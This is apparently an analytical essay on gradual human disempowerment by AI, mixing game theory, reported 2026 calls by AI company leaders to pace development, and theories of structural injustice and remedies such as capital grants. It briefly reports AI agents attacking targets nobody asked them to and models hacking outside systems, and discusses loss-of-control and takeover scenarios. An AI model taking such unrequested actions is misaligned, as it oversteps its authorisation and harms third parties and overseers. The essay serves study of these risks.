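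Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated game. If a company can cheat for two years before its rival notices, it collects T twice, and δ² rather than δ has to meet the old threshold. The required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when T is 5, and from 0.75 to 0.87 when T is 9. Inspectors who catch cheating early could therefore save an agreement between people who don't trust each other at all. They can't help if the two sides refuse to negotiate. Davidson mentions Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia and Ukraine, as cases where people turn down deals that seem to benefit both sides.

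Some leaders may not care enough about the distant future. Davidson imagines a group that accepts a 1% higher risk of doom after 20 years in return for 5% more status until then. He doubts that most people would make this trade if they expected very long lives and already lived extremely well. But leaders may also consider how long they will be in office, which is usually much less than 20 years.

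Good advice might not help much either. One person who replied to Davidson asked why today's political leaders so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. In an example from the AI industry, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Davidson partly agreed with the reply. He thinks AI advisers are more likely to warn leaders about a future in which everybody dies than about one that is much worse than it could have been. If he is right, truthful advice would protect people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

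Someone who welcomes the outcome also has no reason to act on a warning. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Davidson suggests that people might adopt it because it justifies what they are already doing for profit. One reader thought an oligarch might prefer a successor to humanity that needs fewer resources, such as a simulation that replays people's greatest achievements. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would take very few resources.

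He also doubts that beliefs would change so much, because culture often changes radically as an older generation dies, and people in this future would live on. The reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch. At least among today's winners, successionism doesn't seem to be official policy. Altman said in November that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

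Distrust and the chance of a permanent lead seem the strongest of these objections, because they could keep leaders from avoiding the danger even when they understand it and want to. AI might eventually overcome the distrust. Hadshar raises the possibility of AI systems that enforce a deal forever, though she isn't sure anyone could build them. But she worries that a few powerful states would use such a deal to divide the world's resources among themselves for good. That would preserve the winners' power and leave everyone else no way to regain any of it.

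### The calls to slow down in 2026

The events of 2026 are only a partial test of whether the winners can act together. AI companies' leaders were mainly worried about AI that improves too fast for anyone to control, and were not responding to a slow loss of influence over the economy or the state.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not yet a slowdown itself, and said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,224 signatures by the time Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

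The many senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This could matter a great deal in the repeated game, because a company has no reason to be careful unless it believes the others will be.

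On September 12, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a swarm like this could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

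Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

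The evaluators could notice if a company was breaking its promises, which addresses the problem of slow detection. The second step is harder for the companies to take by themselves. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

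On November 30, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

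On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also warn that people might not be able to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, which is closer to Kulveit's view than to Davidson's.

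### Washington's response

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act when the calls began. On September 29, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page voluntary accord. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

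Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Sacks was much less pleased with Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture", where powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big AI companies can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but businesses building small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

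As of early December, members of Congress had proposed bills to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement either. There had been a little progress abroad. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

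### Are the winners organising?

These events give Davidson some support. The leaders of rival companies saw a danger, said so in public and backed similar remedies within months. None of them had to lose control of a company first. They also accepted some inspection, which a company that planned to cheat would probably rather avoid.

But they saw the danger partly because of an alarming incident. Amodei could point to a swarm of agents attacking real targets. If owners slowly stop understanding the plans they approve, there may never be such an incident, and Davidson's extra years might pass without anyone calling for an agreement.

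The leaders may also see the danger and still be unable to stop alone, as many of them say. Anthropic's behaviour gives a rough idea of how far a company will go without its rivals. It delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using new models to improve future ones, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait at least four times as long. On the day it signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced products that make AI more persistent and independent.

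A law could get the companies out of this trap. In the freight example, a fine of 3 for delegating everything would cut the temptation payoff from 5 to 2, below the 3 from cooperating. Even a very impatient owner would then keep the checks, as long as they expected the rival to do the same. The companies seem to want something like this from Washington and haven't got it. But eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, so its inaction is weak evidence of whether it will pass a law.

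Critics argue that the call serves to protect the leaders' position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks who should set the pace. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* made a similar point about an earlier warning from the company.

Amodei accepts part of this. He has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

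An equal wait would also tend to keep the companies in the same order. If one finishes a model two months before its rival and both must wait 90 days to use their models, the first is still two months ahead. Fixed costs would favour all the big companies over newcomers. If audits cost $20 million a year, a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on them, while Anthropic takes in $20 million in less than three hours.

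Still, self-interest can't easily explain why companies trailing Anthropic backed the call, unless they worried more about newcomers than about catching up. The wait would also restrict the companies that train the most powerful models, but not a firm that adapts a small model for its customers. The audits might burden such firms, depending on which models the law covers, so Sacks's objection may be a good reason to exempt them but a weaker one to reject the whole plan.

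The leaders could be sincerely afraid and still prefer a remedy that keeps them in front. Such a remedy might prevent universal disempowerment but leave power concentrated in their own companies. They would give better evidence that they were acting for more than themselves if they supported rules that would take away their lead, such as a longer wait for whichever company was ahead.

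## Whether one theory can cover both stages

A slowdown that kept the leading AI companies in front would leave most people with the complaint they already had, that a few others make the decisions without them. If those companies later lost control themselves, their owners would have a complaint too. One theory of injustice could cover both stages if the two complaints were the same, but a different complaint would need its own theory. It is also possible that a single explanation could account for how power shifts in both stages, while the moral judgments about them differ.

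Each of these answers is partly a reconstruction. Philosophers have applied theories of structural injustice to automation and to today's AI industry, but the theories come from work on housing, clothing factories and caste, where some people are always in charge.

### Lawful acts that produce both stages

One argument for a single theory is that people act in much the same way in both stages. In the second year of the freight story, an owner buys a planning system because her rivals are about to. In the twelfth, she signs a plan that no employee can judge, because a rival's system will have agreed to a similar one by the afternoon. Both acts are legal responses to competition. She doesn't intend the drivers' loss in the first case or her own in the second. If the first act contributes to an injustice without a culprit, it seems arbitrary to use a different theory for the second.

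The political theorist Maeve McKeown, in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's volume, describes how such acts add up. She draws on the sociologist Margaret Archer's idea that people always start in a structure that earlier people left behind. That structure gives them different interests and makes some choices harder, but it doesn't dictate what they do. Their actions then change the structure, often into something none of them wanted, and the next round starts from there. The freight industry could go through many such rounds, and the description would fit whether the owners were winning or losing.

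A person's power in such a structure depends largely on what others are willing to do. In an example McKeown borrows from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, a teacher has power over students because universities and employers take grades seriously, and would lose that power if they stopped. Freight owners similarly have power over drivers because banks, shippers and courts honour the owners' decisions. Once AI systems make the banks' and shippers' decisions, and turn away any company that departs from the expected plan, the same dependence limits the owners' power.

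McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds, according to what powerful people intend, what they can foresee and whether they can change it.

| Kind | Do powerful people intend it? | Can people foresee it? | Can anyone remedy it? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Yes, because they benefit | Yes | Yes, but those who could keep it going | Clothing multinationals that lobby to keep labour cheap |
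| Avoidable | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, but those who could fail to act | Housing that poor tenants can't afford |
| Pure | No | No | No, short of changing the whole system | Possibly climate change |

A case could shift from one kind of injustice to another as the winners lose power. Suppose a freight owner makes $10 million in year 2 and could keep human planners in charge for $2 million. The planners' loss is avoidable. If the owners' association also pays lobbyists to block a minimum rate for drivers because its members benefit from low rates, part of the injustice is deliberate.

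By year 12, bringing back human planners would cost $15 million a year and bankrupt any company that tried it alone. The injustice is still avoidable if a government can require every company to do it together. The injustice becomes pure only when no owner, association or government can still change the structure, and by then the early winners are among its victims.

This sequence is a problem for McKeown's definition, which requires a pure injustice to be both unforeseeable and beyond anyone's power to remedy. Kulveit and colleagues warned of the late stage in 2025, so it would hardly be unforeseeable. An injustice that people foresaw but can no longer remedy fits none of the three kinds. McKeown seems to apply the unforeseeability condition loosely, since she suggests climate change as a candidate for pure injustice even though scientists have warned about it for decades.

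Without that condition, the late stage counts as pure injustice. McKeown doubts that any clear case of pure injustice exists, because someone powerful can nearly always do something. Universal disempowerment might be the first clear case. Someone who wanted to keep the condition could judge people by what they knew and could do when they acted. The owner who dismissed her planners in year 2 would then have contributed to an avoidable injustice that later became irreparable. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if nobody could have steered the car in the last few seconds.

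Jude Browne, who edited the volume with McKeown, prefers to see cases as moving between structural injustice, which nobody can trace to a culprit, and injustice for which someone is at fault, such as discrimination. Delegation could move this way too. An owner who removes the last human check after reading the warnings is closer to being at fault than one who bought a planning system in the first year.

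In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply McKeown's categories to benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models. High scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and as competitive models get more expensive to build, these rewards go increasingly to a few well-funded companies. Smaller labs and marginalised researchers lose out, although most people involved may be doing nothing wrong. Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because those with influence could change how the field tests its models. This supports using McKeown's theory for the early stage, when there are still people with that kind of influence.

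### Small harms and middle ranks

A sceptic could reply that a lost job and the end of human control are too different in scale to belong in one theory. Many people who study AI treat surveillance, biased decisions and job losses as social risks, and reserve the term existential risk for outcomes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's potential to thrive. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

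Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the smaller harms could cause the larger one. On this "accumulative hypothesis", lesser disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual view, the "decisive hypothesis", in which the catastrophe is a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

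Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 10, and each year of disinformation, job losses and falling trust lowers that limit by 1. After one year the limit would be 9, and a banking panic of size 3 would do little lasting damage. After eight years the limit would be 2, and the same panic would make the country collapse.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue that models of AI risk should include more of the ways an existential threat could arise. If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has reason to care about planners losing their jobs.

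However, the accumulative hypothesis is about causes and leaves open whether anyone suffers an injustice. Kasirzadeh also describes a collapse, whereas in the freight story the owners lose control without any trigger, during a run of record dividends.

A collapse might even prevent the late stage of delegation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A country whose banks and power supply were failing might stop building data centres. Its people would be much poorer but might keep whatever control they still had.

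A theory of both stages also has to explain why so many people would go along with a process that harms them. *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality* (Hominh 2024) takes an explanation from B. R. Ambedkar's analysis of the Indian caste system. A caste system has many ranks, whereas theories of oppression often divide people into only oppressors and oppressed. Everyone above the lowest rank has something to lose if the people below them rise.

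Ambedkar's example is the Shudras, the labouring caste. Hominh argues that they would be far better off if caste disappeared. But Ambedkar observed that Shudras committed much of the violence that kept down the Dalits, the people below them. They wanted to pull down the Brahmins at the top, but did not want Dalits to rise to their own level. Ambedkar thought a simpler inequality would have fallen long ago, since those at the bottom would have found allies.

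Hominh sees something similar under capitalism, where some unions have resisted organising the lowest-paid workers for fear of losing their own bargaining position. Differences in rank also redirect people's hopes and anger. A worker who might have hoped for a fairer system hopes for a promotion instead, and people who lose their jobs to broad economic changes blame immigrants.

The theory is easy to apply to freight, although Hominh does not discuss AI. A senior planner keeps a job by holding drivers to the system's low rates, and an executive keeps one by dismissing planners. Even the owners are a middle rank, because larger companies could buy them out or take their customers. They may worry more about falling behind another owner than about a loss of control shared by all owners. People could keep competing even after none of them controlled anything, because they could still compare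 houses and dividends. Graded inequality could therefore help to stabilise both stages.

Yet each hierarchy Hominh describes has people at the top. Some theorists deny that oppression requires a group that maintains it on purpose, but Hominh notes that even their accounts include a privileged group that benefits from it. Graded inequality can explain how the middle ranks help build a structure that harms them, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a structure with no humans at the top is still oppression.

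### When nobody is left to benefit

The main reason to think that the late stage needs its own theory is that it has no top rank. Under Young's definition of structural injustice, some people are under threat while others gain options. Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, splits the definition into three conditions. Social processes must put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation. They must also enrich others, and the harm must come from many people pursuing their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

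Wong applies these conditions to people who lose their jobs to automation or foreign competition. They may lose income, confidence and social standing. The gains go to companies with lower costs, customers, and workers whose skills complement the machines. Wong cites Jaravel and Sager's estimate that trade with China gave American consumers $411,464 in purchasing power for every job it displaced. Those jobs paid about $40,000 a year, so the gain was worth about ten years' pay, but the people who lost their jobs were unlikely to gain the most.

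The early stage of delegation passes Wong's test in much the same way. At the late stage, the enriched group is harder to find, because the power to steer that some humans lost has not gone to other humans.

This objection is reconstructed from Young's wording, and it is weaker than it looks. People can be beneficiaries in her sense without steering society. In her 2005 version, they only need access to an abundance of resources. If the freight owners have lost control but live in luxury, while their former drivers can't pay the rent, the drivers still suffer a structural injustice. Young's definition leaves out only the loss of control that owners and drivers share.

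The definition might cover even that loss if AI systems counted as beneficiaries. But Young has in mind opportunities to develop and exercise one's abilities, and it is unclear whether such opportunities can be good for an AI system. If they can't, the system gains resources without benefiting from them.

A defender of one theory could count the past winners instead, because a social process lasts for years and this one enriched the owners early on. This works well for people who never shared in the gains. For example, a woman born in year 35 who has never had any say in society could point to owners who grew rich in year 5 from decisions that later left her without a say.

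The owners' early gains from AI can give other people a complaint against them, but those gains can't explain why the owners would have a complaint about their own later disempowerment. Suppose ten fishing families each make $1 million by overfishing a lake that only they use, and then the fish die out. The families may have been foolish, or competition may have trapped them, but their earlier profits don't make the loss of the fish an injustice to them.

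The alternative is to drop the condition that someone must gain, as Jonathan Wolff's account does. On his account, the harmed group could be all of humanity. But according to Browne and McKeown, Wolff also thinks that harm from social structures can be a mere misfortune. Anyone who applies his account to the late stage still has to explain why the harm is unjust.

Domination is one possible reason, but philosophers disagree about whether it requires a dominator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett think it does. They are neorepublicans, who hold that you are unfree if someone could interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. The dominator can be a person or a group that can act together. A thousand competing AI-run companies might be neither, so people in a world run by them could be powerless without anyone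 dominating them.

Other philosophers think that structures can dominate people directly. William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as saying this about markets. Regardless of what they believe is worth making, people have to make what is most profitable or lose their business to competitors who do. The freight owners are in this position when they want to serve remote villages at a loss. In some warehouses, algorithms already assign the work and cut the hours of anyone who falls behind, and workers typically have no way to contest these decisions.

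If impersonal forces can dominate people, the late stage could be unjust for the same reason as the early one. But then the market would also have dominated the freight owners in year 1, when they were getting rich, as well as nearly everyone else who has ever run a business. Philosophers call this problem "cheap domination". If domination is unavoidable in ordinary life, it makes little sense to complain about it. A defender of this view could answer that domination comes in degrees, and that an owner who can choose among six suppliers is far freer than one who must sign a plan or go bankrupt. That seems right, but somebody would then have to decide how much pressure is unjust.

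Andreas Schmidt argues that even two exactly matched gunslingers dominate each other, since either could kill the other at any moment. Freight companies that can ruin each other might likewise dominate each other without either coming out ahead. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's will but that neither dominates, because the real complaint against masters and tyrants is about unequal status. If MacRae is right, humans who were all equally powerless would not dominate one another, though they might still have a lower status than the AI systems.

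### What a continuous process can prove

The lack of a clear dividing line between the two stages is a weak argument for covering both with a single theory. Delegation to AI may change gradually and still begin with one wrong and end with another. Similarly, a man who loses a few hairs a day may eventually be bald, and baldness is still different from a full head of hair even though nobody can name the day he became bald.

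This allows one explanation of both stages with a different moral verdict on each. Himmelreich and Lim similarly separate explanation from moral judgment when they treat structural injustice as an explanation combined with a theory of justice. Applying this separation to delegation is a reconstruction, and the hair analogy can't settle whether it is right. Baldness is more of the loss that began with the first hair, and the late stage of delegation might likewise be more of the same wrong. The stages could match in their causes, their wrongs or the people responsible, and each possibility needs a separate test.

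The causes of the two stages look much alike. Kulveit and colleagues write that the danger could arise from current trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. But their argument also depends on humans becoming redundant, which would be unprecedented because economies and states have always needed people. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, emphasised this in his 80,000 Hours interview.

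Defenders of the argument can accept both continuity and a break, because steady change can have an abrupt effect. Water can cool steadily from 5°C to −5°C and still change abruptly when it freezes. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances smoothly while wages rise for years and then collapse. But a break would make history a worse guide. If people have prospered under earlier automation because their labor was still needed, their prosperity is weak evidence about a time when it isn't.

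Suppose a society has ten people and 100 units of influence over it. At the early stage, one person has 91 units and the other nine have 1 each. At the late stage, all ten have 0. If the wrong is that some people have far more say than others, it is gone by the late stage, because the gap has fallen from 90 units to 0. But if the wrong is that people have too little say in what shapes their lives, and 5 units would be enough, it affects nine people at the early stage and all ten at the late stage.

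Hardly anyone would call the late stage more just than the early one, which suggests that inequality wasn't the only thing wrong with the early stage. A defender of a single theory could therefore say that the wrong common to both stages is that people have too little say, and that inequality is an additional wrong that is worst at the early stage. Bales's three forms of disempowerment show how much the two stages overlap.

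| Form of disempowerment | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Domination, where someone has illegitimate power over a person | Drivers who have to take the rate on offer | Disputed, since there may be no dominator |
| Incapacitation, where people can't build flourishing lives | Some dismissed planners | Many people if the loss is absolute, fewer if it is relative |
| Disenfranchisement, where humans don't shape civilisation | No, because a few humans still do | Yes |

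Disenfranchisement is the clearest difference between the two stages, but a driver who had 1 unit of influence might barely notice losing it. Losing the chance to win influence back may be the greater loss. British workers eventually got the vote because other humans had the power to give it to them, and at the late stage no human would have that power.

The two stages differ most in who is responsible. At the early stage, owners, AI developers and governments could change the structure, and McKeown holds people morally responsible if they have that capacity and fail to use it. At the late stage nobody has that capacity, and those who once had it may be dead or may have lost their power. Someone could trace responsibility back to their earlier choices, but every judgement about the late stage would then be about what people did at the early one.

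The two stages have similar causes, but the wrongs are partly different and mostly different people are responsible. Giving both stages the same explanation but judging them separately therefore seems closest to the truth. A single theory could still cover both if its central wrong were having too little say. But that theory would no longer require anyone to gain, and half of Young's definition is about the people who gain.

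### Whether it would be wrong at all

Some people doubt that the late stage should be condemned. One reader of Millidge's essay on capital expects AI to disempower humanity, perhaps peacefully, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. On this view, a shrinking human share seems terrible mainly to people with a strong loyalty to their own species. Parents expect their children to control the future, and capable AI systems might deserve control too. The reader compares humans to aristocrats, many of whom profited from industrial reforms and came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance.

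People could keep getting richer while their share fell, so their complaint would have to be about losing control, or about how long their wealth would last without it.

Another reader replied that this view amounts to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. People who learn to value whatever ends up in charge will approve of any outcome, so their approval can't show that the outcome is good. The reader also doubted that AI systems would care about humans in return if humans didn't seem to care themselves.

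The aristocracy is also a less helpful precedent than it seems. Its loss was easier to accept because millions of other people gained votes and better lives. Human disempowerment is similar only if the lives of AI systems can go well or badly for them. If they can't, humans would lose their influence and nobody would gain it. If they can, AI systems might really gain, which could make them Young's missing beneficiary. But that gain could also help to justify the outcome, because a world in which humans kept everything might be unjust to AI systems.

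A different defence appeals to the rules of competition. Wong discusses the philosopher Tom Parr's argument that a company may permissibly harm workers by automating, because it is playing its part in a competition that society has good reason to preserve. By the same argument, the human share of wealth might permissibly shrink if AI-run companies did better. Wong replies that rules can produce structural injustice even when each company that follows them is blameless. A simpler reply is that society preserves such competition largely because people gain from it, as shippers gain from cheaper freight. If humans stopped gaining and could no longer change the rules, this justification would no longer apply.

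A handover to AI that reliably did what people wanted would be harder to condemn. Bales leaves open whether some forms of human disempowerment might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it. If well-aligned AI replaced the dictator, almost everyone might be better off.

Neorepublicans would object that people who couldn't overrule an AI ruler would be unfree however well it treated them. They think a kind slave owner who never interferes still dominates the people he enslaves, because he could change his mind and nothing would stop him.

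The comparison with a slave owner may not hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allows that an internal restraint can reduce domination if it makes someone unable to interfere, as a deep neurosis might. An AI system that was unable, not just unwilling, to act against people's interests might meet that standard. But people would have to know before the handover which kind of system they had, because they couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

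Some feminist philosophers reject the neorepublican standard because it seems to imply that a devoted carer dominates a patient merely by being able to harm her. They see domination only where the carer abuses that power. If they are right, well-aligned AI could rule without dominating anyone.

The terms of the handover may matter more than how well the AI treats people. Suppose all 100 adults in a town vote to let an AI system run the water supply. They have delegated a job and kept control if a later vote can take it back. But if the first vote is irrevocable, then 60 years later most of the residents will never have agreed to it, and they will be unable to change it even if the water is excellent. A system that did what people wanted would presumably let them keep the option to reverse the handover if they valued it. The easiest handover to defend is therefore one that people can really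 reverse, since they still have the power to steer.

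## Whether the same remedies work at both stages

A handover to AI stays reversible only if people work to keep it that way. A freight company, for example, would have to continue training planners it doesn't need this year. Somebody has to pay for the training, but nobody in this example has broken a rule that would clearly make them responsible for the cost.

### Who has a duty to act

Young developed a theory of responsibility for such cases. The usual approach, which she calls the liability model, is to find whoever caused a harm and punish them or make them pay. She keeps this model for wrongdoers, such as factory managers who break labour law. But where ordinary lawful behaviour produces an injustice, she proposes a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares responsibility for changing it.

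This responsibility is mostly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. One shopper who refuses to buy sweatshop clothes doesn't change conditions in the factories, and one shipper who boycotts AI-planned freight wouldn't restore any planner's job. Although the victims aren't to blame, they share the responsibility too, because they have the most to gain from change and know things about their work that outsiders don't.

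In a longer version of the same essay, Young began to set out how people should decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* lists her four grounds for deciding. People have power if they can change the process, and privilege if they can bear the burden of changing it. They have an interest if they would gain from the change, and collective ability if they already belong to an organisation that can act, such as a union or a religious group.

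Among the early winners, governments and AI companies have the most power. A government can require every freight company to keep human planners, and a developer can decide how well its system explains a plan. The leading AI companies also have some collective ability, since they have already signed a joint accord. Wealthy shareholders mainly have privilege. Someone with $50 million in shares could lose a tenth of that and live as before. Few of these shareholders could change a company alone, but large funds that vote together could.

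Early adopters have less power than their profits suggest, because a freight owner who keeps her human planners may lose customers to rivals who don't. She can still push, through her trade association, for a rule that binds her rivals too. Young mentions this as a typical argument for labour laws, since employers who want to treat workers decently then needn't fear that less scrupulous ones will undercut them.

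### When the winners expect to lose too

In the clothing trade, the workers have the strongest interest in change, but the big brands have more of the power. Delegation to AI seems similar as long as the winners expect to keep winning. If they came to believe Kulveit and colleagues, some of the actions they have a duty to take would also be in their own interest.

Winners who fear losing power to AI have a reason to support remedies that protect human control, but not necessarily those that share it. Suppose a freight owner would pay up to $5 million a year to keep real control of her company. She would support a rule that keeps human planners in charge at a cost of $2 million. A minimum rate for drivers might cost her only $1 million, but it does nothing for her control, so she would need a moral reason to support it.

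Early winners may also lose their power before they use it. Gunnemyr (2020) argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. A bystander can have a duty to save a drowning child, and a participant can have an excuse or a weightier obligation. On this view, an owner whose resistance would only bankrupt her might have an excuse, while a rich country that had hardly used AI might have a duty because it could still help.

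Gunnemyr also reads Young as leaving people some choice about how to act. Parents should make sure their children learn to swim, for example, but they can largely choose how and when. They have less choice if the family is about to move to a house on a lake. The early winners may be in a similar position, because they could lose the ability to act if they wait. Under a forward-looking theory, no duties remain once no human can change the process, so people at the early stage have the duty to prevent the late one.

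### Two tests for each remedy

A remedy for the early stage should reduce inequality among people, and a remedy for the late stage should keep humans able to steer society. Most proposals are better at one of these than the other.

| Remedy | Does it reduce inequality among people? | Does it preserve human control? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash payments from AI taxes | Yes, quickly | Not by itself, and it may weaken citizens' hold on the state | The state can stop paying |
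| Progressive taxes on capital and inheritance | Yes | Partly, if they also reach AI-run organisations | Capital can move abroad |
| Wide ownership of AI capital | Yes | Only if owners can overrule managers | Small owners have little reason to supervise |
| Taxes on AI use | Depends on who gets the revenue | Very little | Much AI use would escape the tax |
| Limits on AI property and autonomy | No | Yes, while they last | Obeying them alone is expensive |

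### Cash payments and the shifted burden

The simplest remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and send everyone a cheque. A country of 10 million people that raised $300 billion a year this way could pay each person $30,000 a year. A dismissed planner with no shares could then pay the rent, whatever happened to the freight industry.

Kulveit and colleagues object that such payments move the problem from the economy to the state, which they call shifting the burden. Suppose a driver pays $12,000 a year in tax. The state would lose that money if he stopped working, so it has a reason to keep him healthy and willing to work. Once he lives on a $30,000 payment, the state would save that amount by cutting him off. He has lost the little economic leverage he had over the state, which now has a lot over him.

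People with little economic power would rely on the state to make up for it, just when the state had less reason to listen to them. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made media, it gains power over what they see and read. Giving voters more direct control of the state has the opposite risk, because whoever shapes the culture can then steer the state through the voters.

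By this argument, a state could stop paying with little harm to itself, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. Many pensioners live on state payments and still have considerable political influence. But they share a country with workers who pay taxes and expect to retire. Nobody knows how a state would treat its people if nearly all of them depended on its payments.

### Handing out capital instead of cash

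Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time grant of capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Someone with $500,000 invested at 10% would have $50,000 a year without a new government decision each time.

Kulveit answered that property rights seem so stable to people in countries like Britain and America only because a state enforces them. Davidson asked why depending on the state would matter more than it does today, when people already depend on it completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a single theft does limited damage to a person who can still earn wages. A pensioner who loses his pension has no wages to fall back on and may starve.

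A government can end yearly payments by leaving them out of the next budget. To take back capital, it would have to confiscate property from millions of legal owners, and richer owners might resist for fear of being next. Capital is therefore safer than yearly payments, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might still find a way to take only the small holdings.

Davidson's scheme would also protect people's income better than their share of wealth. An endowment that pays out all its interest stays at $500,000. If a neighbour starts with $5 million and reinvests half of the same 10% return, she has about $57 million after 50 years, which is 115 times the endowment, up from ten times at the start. People could keep up with her by spending only half their interest, but they would have to live on $25,000 a year at first.

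Trammell and Patel suggest a maximum spending rate to stop people with little capital from using it up, and a minimum rate to stop the richest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. American foundations already have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. They admit that a minimum for individuals would amount to a rather clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

Small owners would also need access to good investments. Trammell and Patel propose letting some banks invest savings deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public. Either change could narrow the gap between small and large investors' returns.

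Neither would do much for human control. Small shareholders rarely have a reason to study a company's plans, so spreading ownership more widely could make AI managers harder to supervise, unless the small owners have a body that votes for them and can overrule the managers. Whoever ran that body would hold a great deal of power.

### Could democracy survive without valuable labour?

All these schemes assume that citizens can still make the state act. Trammell and Patel think this is feasible even after labour has lost most of its value. They also expect redistribution to get easier. One reason, which they take from Piketty, is that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than inequality from work. Voters might therefore equalise incomes from capital without setting a precedent for violating people's rights in general.

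If workers' political power came from industry's need for them, one way to preserve it would be to steer technology so that the economy always needs workers. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless and compare the situation to physical fitness. Work used to keep people fit, and obesity rose as work became less physical, but the solution was to exercise at the gym rather than return to farm work. Democracies could likewise try to deliberately create the popular power that used to come with having a job.

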